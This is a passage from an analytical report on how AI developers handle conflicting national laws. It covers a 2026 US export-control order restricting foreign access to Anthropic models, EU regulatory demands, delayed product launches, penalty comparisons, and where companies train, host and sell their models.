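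The government's best answer is probably distillation, the training of a "student" model on another model's answers, which could give a customer part of the model's ability without its weights. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is more helpful for foreign users inside the country than for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. But an API doesn't send any of the model's own code, and the distillation argument hardly applies to a customer who asks only a few questions.

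Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein wrote before the letter became public, and he too doubted that remote use is an export. Lutnick's order, as written, would probably have been hard to defend in court if an ordinary API customer had challenged it, although judges often defer to the government on national security.

Commerce might have had a stronger legal basis in a neighbouring rule, § 744.6, which restricts Americans from providing services that support military intelligence in the same group of countries. The government would not have to treat API access as an export to apply that rule. But the rule would have covered only services that help military intelligence users, so it could not have justified cutting off a Canadian software company.

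### Three questions that remain open

No court has decided whether API access is an export. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because its Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export statute. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reported in July that the company had dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

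Another customer would face the same timing problem and a legal obstacle. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to show that Commerce went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution. Arguing that the decision was merely unreasonable would probably fail.

The second open question is whether BIS will put model weights back on its published list. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown describes the control as unenforced and the Harvard essay calls it rescinded, but Lutnick did not rely on it. No listing for weights appears to have replaced it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS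 could use a temporary category for newly controlled items, which would at least give every developer the same published threshold.

Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign persons who use a controlled item through a network connection, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The House passed the bill in January 2026. In June it was still in the Senate, where a companion bill was before the Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

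Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not strong, because legislators sometimes propose a law just to remove doubt, and American courts give little weight to bills that have not passed.

### Sorting users by nationality

To serve Americans while the order was in force, Anthropic would have had to work out who counted as a "foreign person", which does not mean the same thing as "foreigner". The table applies the terms of the 12 June letter to five people, assuming that using a model counts as receiving it.

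| User | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian citizen in Toronto | Yes | Foreign person, and outside the US |
| American citizen in Paris | Probably | The letter covered any destination worldwide as well as any foreign person |
| Indian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa | Yes | Deemed export to India |
| French researcher in Boston with a green card | No | Permanent residents are not foreign persons |
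| Iranian refugee in Texas | No | The regulations protect refugees in the same way |

Developers know much less than this about most of their users. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* observes that access to a cloud model requires little more than an email address, an IP address and a registration. An IP address gives a rough location, which a user can disguise, and does not show citizenship.

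Even a good check makes many mistakes at this scale. Suppose a developer has 10 million users in the United States and 4% of them are foreign persons. A check that is right 99% of the time would wrongly admit 4,000 foreign persons and shut out 96,000 people entitled to use the model. Each wrong admission might be an unlicensed export. Civil penalties do not require intent and can reach about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Switching the model off for everyone was drastic, but it was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

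With more time, a developer could check passports or other documents. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls for users' nationality. Other laws would also apply to such controls.

#### Discrimination between customers

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act bars businesses from discriminating by citizenship or immigration status, except where federal law requires it. A developer could therefore obey an order like Lutnick's without violating the Act. It might lose the exception if it blocked more people than the order required, for instance by accepting only American passports, which would exclude permanent residents.

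European law could produce a true conflict if the US treated EU countries differently. The EU's Geo-blocking Regulation generally forbids online traders to refuse customers because of their nationality or residence within the Union. Its exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law. If a US licence let a developer serve Germans but not Poles, the developer would break the regulation by offering the model to German consumers and refusing Polish ones. It could avoid the conflict by withdrawing the model from the whole EU. The June order treated all EU citizens alike, so this problem did not arise.

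#### Collecting passports under privacy law

HSF Kramer reported that Anthropic changed its privacy policy while its models were offline, to say that it might collect data on citizenship and nationality. Under the GDPR, an American order would not justify collecting such data from Europeans, so Anthropic would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests and show that it needed the data. Matching a face to a passport photograph would be subject to stricter rules on biometric data.

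These duties look compatible with a narrow passport check. A specialist company could inspect the passport, tell the developer only whether the person may use the model, and delete the image. American export rules require companies to keep records for five years, but a record of the check's result, date and method might be enough. The developer would find it much harder to justify collecting every European user's passport in case the US government issued another order.

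#### Contracts with foreign customers

Legion said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Suppliers commonly reserve the right to suspend a service when the law requires it. If a contract has no such clause, a court would have to decide whether the American order excuses the developer, and the answer may depend on which country's law governs the contract.

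The EU Blocking Statute would not have helped a European customer, because the export statute is not among the American laws it lists. A customer that won its case would normally receive money rather than access. The developer can obey the order and pay the damages, so its contracts rarely prevent it from complying, though they make compliance more expensive.

#### Foreign researchers on the staff

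An order that covers a developer's own employees can lock out people needed to repair the model. Rozenshtein warned that this might happen at Anthropic and that a lasting control would make it hard for American developers to recruit abroad. A company can move an engineer on a work visa to other projects while it applies for a licence. It is not allowed to respond by hiring only American citizens, because US immigration law prohibits most citizenship discrimination in hiring unless another law requires it, and export law allows permanent residents and refugees to see controlled technology. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

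American arms-export rules caused similar trouble abroad for years. Australian defence companies had to ask state tribunals for exemptions from discrimination law so they could keep employees of certain nationalities away from American technology. In 2011 the State Department changed its rules to let foreign companies clear many of these employees by screening them for ties to countries of concern, rather than judging them by nationality alone.

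In his second letter, Lutnick took a similar approach, approving whole organisations along with their foreign employees. Such a list avoids most individual nationality checks for a model with a few dozen institutional users, but it is little help for a public service such as Fable 5, which Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### Was it a kill switch against allies?

Many European politicians took the shutdown as proof that Washington could turn off their technology. Philippe Latombe, a French politician challenging the EU–US data framework, called it a clear case of a "kill switch". The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. The Next Web reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, also lost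 access. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank focused on relations with Europe, concluded that the United States had shown it could use access to AI as a foreign policy lever.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, replied in a commentary for IAPP that the order was probably not aimed at allies. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, and seemed content when it did. They had no obvious power to order a full withdrawal directly. Export law covers use by foreign persons but not an American's use of an American model at home. The main emergency-powers statute requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to recalling a product. Christakis therefore thinks the officials used export controls because they were the fastest option, and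 that the order singled out foreigners because export law applies to them.

He argues that nationality is a poor test of danger, because the order covered a French engineer protecting a hospital but not a criminal with an American passport. He also criticises the secrecy and the failure to warn allies.

Christakis's explanation fits the first two weeks better than the last four days. From 26 June, approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 again, but Anthropic's European partners still could not. Anthropic was still negotiating to bring back its international partners when the controls ended, and ENISA did not receive the model until September. The officials may not have wanted to hurt Europe, but they began restoring access with American organisations.

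Washington's intentions also matter less to a European hospital than to a diplomat. If a supplier can lose permission to serve foreigners within hours, the hospital needs a fallback whatever the reason, and Rostoum is right about that. Her stronger claim, that the order showed the administration using a foreign-policy lever, needs evidence that the administration wanted something from allied governments, but its recorded demands were all addressed to Anthropic.

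### Using export controls again

American officials have since made clear that they might repeat the order. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary testing scheme. In October a White House official named export controls as one way to pressure AI developers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that they were appropriate for keeping companies in line, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). Michael also handles relations with the developers as a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force. He said Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model, and that people could count on the president "to act with urgency" if a real problem arose.

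These remarks make Christakis's account of June seem a less complete guide to what comes next. Officials may have first chosen export controls because they had no other tool, but they now describe the controls as a general way to discipline developers. A developer that declines a nominally voluntary test has to consider whether it might lose its foreign customers.

In November BIS also tightened its control of remote computing, but by a different legal route. BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule works because somebody has to ship or transfer a physical chip. BIS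 could not easily use the same approach for a model that stays on American servers, so a new order against API access would probably face the same doubts as the last order.

Those doubts may not deter anyone for long enough to matter. If, before the end of 2027, an American developer refuses a government request to withdraw a released model, there is perhaps a two in three chance that Commerce will send another "is informed" letter within a month. Refusals will probably be rare, because developers saw what happened to Anthropic, so the overall chance of another order restricting foreigners' access to a named American model by the end of 2027 seems closer to one in three.

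If such an order comes, it will more likely than not be lifted or greatly relaxed within three months. There is about a one in ten chance that a court will have ruled by then on whether API access is an export. Institutional customers in the United States might keep their access this time if the developer already had a list of approved organisations. Ordinary users everywhere would probably lose access for at least a few days. If Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act first, an order could last much longer, because the Act would remove the best legal argument the developer's customers have against it.

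## Choosing a response when both laws cannot be obeyed

A developer facing conflicting laws can ask one government for relief, apply the stricter rule everywhere, sell different versions in different countries, delay or withdraw the product, challenge an order in court, or break one law and accept the penalty. It would normally try these in roughly that order, because the later options cost more and are harder to reverse. It can also combine them, for instance by applying for a licence during a court case. Applying the stricter rule everywhere helps only when the laws differ but can both be obeyed, so a developer in a true conflict has to skip that option.

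### Asking for relief

A licence or waiver removes the conflict if an official has the power to grant one. The developer must specify the model, the recipients and the use it wants covered. It can also ask for the demand to be narrowed, for example to written answers instead of access to the weights. OpenAI's 2025 settlement with the publishers had a similar effect by exempting most European users' chats from the duty to keep deleted logs.

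Officials may refuse a developer's request, or answer it after the other government's deadline has passed. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would not offer its new assistant, Siri AI, on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), Apple said the Commission had rejected its plan to open up gradually over 18 months. A Commission spokesman replied that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, and that the Commission would not grant one.

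Meta had an easier time in Britain, where it did not need an exemption. It launched Muse, an agent that books and buys things for its users, after discussions with the ICO, the data-protection regulator. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) records that Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. This gave Meta a working relationship with the regulator, but it must still comply fully with data-protection law.

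### The stricter rule and the Brussels effect

Companies sometimes adopt EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It requires a market too valuable to leave, an EU rule stricter than those elsewhere, and a product that is expensive to offer in separate versions. When all three conditions are met, customers in the United States may get protections that no legislature there has passed.

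A developer rarely needs a second training run to offer a different version of a frontier model in Europe. It can add a filter or remove a feature for European users at a small fraction of the cost of training. Training separate models would be much more expensive, and for that reason Mia Hoffman, a researcher at Georgetown University, expects developers to release the same models in Europe and America, according to TechTarget's *U.S. could feel effects of EU AI Act as companies comply*. Customers everywhere benefit if a developer tests a model for the AI Office or protects its weights from theft.

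When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, only the product was late in Europe, not the model. European developers could use the model through the API on the same day as Americans, but the web app, which used the same weights, arrived in the EU 71 days later.

OpenAI may be applying the stricter rule. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that the company explained in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the EU's Code of Practice. However, OpenAI had published its own safety framework in 2023, before the Code existed, so some of the resemblance may come from Europe copying the industry. A company that already follows one set of rules has good reason to want other governments to accept them, and TechTarget reported that OpenAI also asked California's governor to align the state's rules for frontier models with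 the Code.

Privacy policies offer another test of the Brussels effect. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that AI developers still use the GDPR's terms in their policies, but that the AI Act has left "only faint traces". Only Mistral, a French company, referred to the Act explicitly, in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the Act's duties for models mostly concern testing and documentation, which a privacy policy would not normally mention.

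The effect therefore seems to apply to frontier models, but only partly. It should be strongest for safety testing and the security of model weights, and weakest for consumer features.

### Different versions by country

A developer can vary a product by country only if it knows where its users are and can change the regulated part separately. Meta did this when it brought its AI assistant to Europe in 2025. The Day After AI's *Meta AI Launches Across Europe with Text-Only Features for GDPR Compliance* describes a text-only chatbot and smart glasses that could not analyse what the wearer saw. Meta could limit both products this way without building a separate model for Europe.

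A developer can't rely on separate versions if the law applies to something they all share, such as the weights. It may also lack the information to sort its users, which led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone in June 2026. Separate versions have one legal advantage in the United States, because the FTC has warned companies against applying foreign rules to Americans through uniform global policies.

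### Delayed and withheld launches

A developer can usually stay out of a market without an official's permission, but it loses revenue. Withdrawing a product also doesn't cancel duties that arose while it was on sale. For example, a developer that withdraws a model after a serious incident in Europe still has to report the incident.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, provides the best evidence on how often developers delay or withhold models. It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

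GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data-protection rules on training with personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more obstacles than text products. GovAI finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delay, but the study's data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. GovAI inferred the reasons from public sources, which presumably include the companies' own explanations, so 56 may be too high.

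Meta supplied some of the best-known cases:

- In 2024 it withheld a Llama model that could handle images and sound, blaming the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*.
- In April 2025 it released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported.
- Its chatbots for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States, according to the same article.

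More recent gaps have been shorter. Meta launched the Muse agent in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). It reached Britain in November and the EU on 7 December, according to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026).

The GovAI study found that delays had generally become less common, and that none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. The companies did restrict some models, including Mythos, to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national-security concerns may now be a greater obstacle to European access than regulation. Markeviciute's Euronews report on the study, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026), goes further than the study when it describes data-protection rules as "stalling AI adoption".

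### Meta and the Code of Practice

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Eight days later Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote (quoted in Kroet, 2025). He objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures far beyond the AI Act.

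Refusing to sign the EU's Code of Practice was lawful because the Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, so it has to prove by other means that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission expects that to take more work. Companies that sign still face scrutiny, and the Commission has questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

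Meta has since signed a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, took this as a sign that the company had accepted the European approach. That may be too generous, since a labelling code requires much less than a code on catastrophic risks. In June 2026, Meta was also the only major US developer that had not agreed to the US government's voluntary model reviews, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*. Its resistance to the Code therefore seems to come at least partly from a general dislike of outside review.

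In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that publishing the weights under a genuinely open licence could spare Meta some documentation under the AI Act. That exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so it might not have helped much. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, later cited security and performance as reasons to keep the model proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

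### Challenging an order in court

A developer can challenge an order in court only if a judge can review it, and the developer usually has to obey the order in the meantime. American courts generally expect a party to follow an injunction while it appeals. A party that disobeys often can't defend itself against criminal contempt by showing later that the injunction was wrong. In the EU, a company normally has about two months to challenge a Commission decision, and the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

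Challenging an order in court can help a developer even if the challenge fails. OpenAI failed to overturn the order to keep deleted chats, but later obtained the settlement that exempted most European users from it. Litigation can also help a developer in the other country, because it is evidence of a good-faith effort to comply with that country's law. It is a poor remedy for an order that lasts 18 days, and no remedy if the developer needs an answer within a few days.

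### Breaking one law and accepting the penalty

Sometimes every other response fails, and the developer has to decide which law to break. Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023 is the closest example from a frontier developer, though Meta maintained that its data transfers were lawful. Since 2025, no frontier developer appears to have openly broken an AI rule and accepted the penalty.

Suppose an American developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €3 billion from the EU. The AI Office demands a month of API access to a model, but a US order requires a licence before any foreign person uses it. The developer has applied for a licence, and the Commerce Department has not answered. Suppose also that the AI Office's testers would log in 200 times and that American officials would treat each login as a separate violation. This example is hypothetical, but the legal maximums in the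 table are real.

| | Refuse the AI Office | Give access without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fines for the company | 3% × €20 billion = €600 million | Civil: 200 × about $375,000 = $75 million; criminal: 200 × $1 million = $200 million |
| Personal liability | None under the AI Act | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation for anyone who breaks the law wilfully |
| Other sanctions | Restriction or withdrawal of the model in the EU | Loss of the right to export controlled American technology |
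| Can the developer reverse its choice? | Yes, by giving access later | No, because testers would keep what they had learned |

Letting the AI Office in would probably be a mistake, even though the maximum European fine is more than twice the American total. The developer can pay its employees' fines, but they would have to serve any prison sentences themselves, and a government letter naming the model would make it much easier for prosecutors to prove that the employees acted knowingly.

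The European fine would also probably be far below its maximum. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and a developer that had applied for a licence and offered an alternative would have a reasonable case for leniency. With a one-in-four chance of a fine at a tenth of the maximum, the expected cost would be 0.25 × €60 million = €15 million. Losing the EU market for three months could cost up to €750 million in revenue, so the developer should worry more about a restriction than a fine.

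The best course is probably to obey the American order, keep pressing for the licence, and offer the AI Office something narrower, such as having American employees run the office's own tests and send it the scores. The developer should keep answering the office's other questions, because refusing a request for information can bring a separate fine, as Stan notes.

Different facts could reverse the answer. If the US government had only asked the developer to refuse, as the NSA reportedly asked companies to pause their cryptography work, there would be no American penalty to weigh against the European one. The American maximum could also be much higher if the developer instead defied the order by continuing to sell to every EU customer. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of a transaction, so a year's sales of €3 billion could expose it to penalties of €6 billion. For a small developer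 with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the European limit of €15 million would apply instead, equal to 15% of its turnover.

### Do companies exaggerate conflicts?

CEPA reported that many European policymakers believe American companies delay products to make a political point, while the companies insist that they are being prudent. A company does gain from blaming the law. Customers who want the product may blame Brussels, and the company may win a weaker rule or avoid admitting that the product was not ready. GovAI attributes nine of its 68 cases mainly to causes other than the law, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support.

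Meta's record gives the suspicion some support. All four companies in the study faced the same European laws, yet Meta delayed or withheld releases most often. Its products may have carried more legal risk, since it trains on social-media posts and publishes some of its model weights, but its own choices must explain part of the difference. But delays became less common as regulators clarified the data-protection rules, as one would expect if the companies had been honestly unsure of the law.

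A company that claims a conflict should be able to produce the exact order or provision that prevents it from complying, the exemptions it sought, and the narrower compliance it offered. This evidence would help to expose an exaggerated conflict. Meta cited no provision in its 2024 statement about an "unpredictable" environment. In June 2026, Anthropic could point to a specific government letter, although people disagreed about whether the letter was lawful.

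Apple's claim about Siri AI is harder to judge. Apple named the DMA and described a proposal, but the Commission denied that the proposal amounted to compliance. Publishing the proposal and the Commission's reply would settle much of the argument. Even if Apple's account is right, it did not face a true conflict of laws, because its reason for keeping rivals out was its own view of how to protect its users, not another country's law.

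Governments can mislead people too. A regulator may insist that nothing prohibits a launch even though its reading of the law would make the product unsafe or unprofitable. A government may also forbid a company to disclose the order that would prove the company's case. Britain, for example, barred Apple from discussing the encryption notice it had received. An outside lawyer with permission to read such an order could at least confirm that it exists.

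### A record that others can check

The developer should write its record as events happen, because a justification written after a fine will persuade few people. It should attach the original letters and keep privileged legal advice in a separate file. For the invented developer above, the record could fit on one page:

| Entry | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| EU demand | Article 92 request of 1 March for API access; deadline 31 March; copy attached |
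| US order | Commerce Department letter of 20 February; licence required for any foreign person; copy attached |
| Why it cannot obey both | The testers are French and German citizens, and no licence exception applies |
| Relief sought | Licence application of 3 March; request to the AI Office for more time on 4 March; replies attached |
| Narrower compliance offered | On 6 March, an offer to have American staff run the AI Office's tests and send the scores |
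| Decision | No access without a licence; decided by the general counsel on 10 March and reported to the board |
| Next review | 24 March, or at once if either government changes its position |

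## Deciding where to train, host and sell models

A developer that expects the same conflict to recur may try to avoid it by moving part of its business. Lawyers call it regulatory arbitrage when a company arranges its activities to come under lighter rules without changing much of what it does. Whether this works depends on what the company moves, because a developer chooses at least five locations and each puts it under a different government's power.

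| Location | Whose power it changes | What a move leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | The home government, which can give orders to the company and its directors and may review a sale of the business | Rules tied to sales, and export law on technology the company takes along |
| Research staff | The state where they work, which can question them, search their office or stop them leaving | Other states' power over the servers and the parent company |
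| Training compute | The state where the data centre stands, and any state that controls exports of its chips | Duties in the countries where the developer sells the finished model |
| Servers for users | The state where the servers stand, which can search them | Orders to a parent company that controls what is on them |
| Markets served | The customers' governments, which can fine the developer or ban the model | The home government's power over the company |

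Where a developer hosts a model matters because any server that answers users' requests needs the model's weights. A developer that trains in Texas but serves Europeans from Frankfurt therefore keeps a copy of the weights, its most valuable asset, in Germany.

### Why a new headquarters changes so little

Suppose a French developer moves its headquarters from Paris to London to avoid the AI Act. The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, so the developer has the same duties as long as it keeps its EU customers. It will usually also have to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, because it is now a provider from outside the EU.

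If an American developer moved to Singapore, US export law would still apply to weights it had trained in Texas, because the law covers American-origin technology wherever it goes. Sending the weights to Singapore would be an export, though not every such export needs a licence. A US rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed model weights from the list of controlled items, as Morrison Foerster notes, but the Commerce Department could still require a licence by letter, as it did in June.

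Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States also claims power over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, including advanced AI chips from Taiwan. The Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have extended this approach to some closed model weights, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). A model trained in France on American chips could then have come under US export law. Without that rule, US law generally applies to the chips but not to the weights that a foreign company trains on them.

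### Two sites for the same weights

Suppose the French developer stays in Paris and sells a closed model only in Europe. It trained the model in France without controlled American technology. To run the model, it can rent servers in Texas from an American cloud company or buy its own and put them near Paris.

| Order | Weights in Texas | Weights near Paris |
|---|---|---|
| US licence duty on moving the weights | Can apply, because US export law covers foreign technology while it is in the United States | Has no obvious basis |
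| US search warrant | Reaches the servers directly | Does not reach the servers without French help |
| French search warrant | Does not reach the servers without American help | Reaches the servers directly |
| AI Office demand for a copy | Binds the developer, but sending the copy could need a US licence | Binds the developer, and needs no US licence |

With a single letter, the US government could stop a French company from moving its own model from the Texas site to France. A backup in Paris would solve that problem if the company had trained the model in Paris, but if it had trained the model in Texas, US officials could argue that even the backup was American-origin technology.

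The US could still use its laws to block replacement chips for the Paris site, though it could not recall the weights. If the developer rented the Paris servers from an American cloud company, a US court might also be able to order that company to produce data it controlled. An American developer would gain much less from a Paris site, because its weights would still be subject to US export law and French officials could search for them too.

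### Chinese developers and rented chips

US chip controls are the clearest evidence that law can change where AI work is done. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese companies have responded partly by using chips elsewhere. *Asia Times* describes ByteDance, TikTok's parent, as expanding in Malaysia to get round the controls. *The New York Times* reported that another company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

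On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department reminded exporters that companies with a Chinese parent had needed a licence to buy the chips since 2023, wherever they were based, according to Greenberg Traurig. Quartz (2026) reported doubts about whether subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia had obtained those licences. Renting was different because a Malaysian company could own the chips and sell only the computing time.

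The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers rented computing power. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those behind social-media feeds.

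"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform about 3 × 10^17 and would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A Chinese developer could still use such a cluster for research or to serve some customers, but could hardly train a competitive frontier model on it. Morrison Foerster points out that the limit also covers linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one customer's work across connected buildings.

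Moonshot, a Beijing developer, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The report says Moonshot's rival Z.AI may not release its next flagship model until 2027. But Z.AI was already late, partly because American developers had become better at stopping distillation. The rule was a week old when the report appeared, so these were expectations rather than measured effects.

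Some of the computing may return to China. Since January 2026 the US has considered licences for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie. Data centres in Asia have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, according to a headline in The Business Times.

China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures two days before the US data-centre chip rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). If China ordered companies not to comply with the rule, a data-centre company operating in both countries could face a true conflict. It would need a US licence to keep serving its Chinese customers, and might break Chinese law by dropping them.

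### Manus leaves China and comes back

The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and coding, began in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese offices. Caixin Global (2025) linked the move to foreign demand and the US–China technology dispute. According to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026), the move also put the company outside American limits on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on moving intellectual property and capital abroad.

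Meta bought Manus that December for about $2 billion. On 8 January, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese law, according to the law firm Withers. The authorities reportedly stopped two founders from leaving China during the review (Forster and Kua, 2026, *How China block of AI deal could stop 'Singapore-washing'*). On 27 April, China's economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the purchase.

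O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) identifies the acquisition as the first completed deal that China unwound under its 2021 rules on foreign investment. The one-sentence order referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company, which the law firm takes as a sign that officials were looking past Manus's Singapore registration.

Meta maintained that the purchase was lawful but began to comply. From the start of June, it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). Early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back, and Manus considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). In August, Manus told some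 users that it would delete the data they had generated since the acquisition (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). By October, it was competing in China again (Yu, *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*, 2026).

China could enforce the order even though the buyer was American and the seller Singaporean. Two founders were apparently within its reach, and Chinese advertisers accounted for about 11% of Meta's revenue in 2024. Neither company has said how much these facts mattered.

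O'Melveny concludes that moving a company's headquarters abroad does not end Chinese jurisdiction over technology or people that came from China. That seems right, but China took no action against Manus in Singapore for months and acted only after the sale to Meta. Asia Times argues that Beijing accepts relocation as long as the core technology, data and intellectual property do not go to foreigners.

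Manus is also an imperfect precedent for frontier developers because it runs on other companies' models and has no weights of its own. The Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) sees Manus's research capacity, including its engineers and their know-how, as the sensitive asset. If China would undo a $2 billion deal to protect that capacity, it would probably object even more strongly to the sale of a company such as DeepSeek.

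Some founders have concluded that they should leave China earlier, and DIGITIMES reports that many now incorporate abroad from the first day. Beijing would have less claim on a company that never had a Chinese parent or Chinese research staff. Such a company would also fall outside the American tests for Chinese ownership. However, the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

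### TikTok and ownership tests

TikTok tried to satisfy the US government without changing its owner, the Chinese company ByteDance. It said it had spent about $1.5 billion on Project Texas, which put American users' data on servers run by Oracle, an American company, and gave a separate subsidiary control over access. US officials still objected that ByteDance's engineers in China worked on the recommendation algorithm and that ByteDance had to obey Chinese law.

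A 2024 US law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or lose access to US app stores and hosting. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A year later, a new joint venture took charge of American users' data and of retraining the algorithm on that data. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX, each took 15% of the venture, and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

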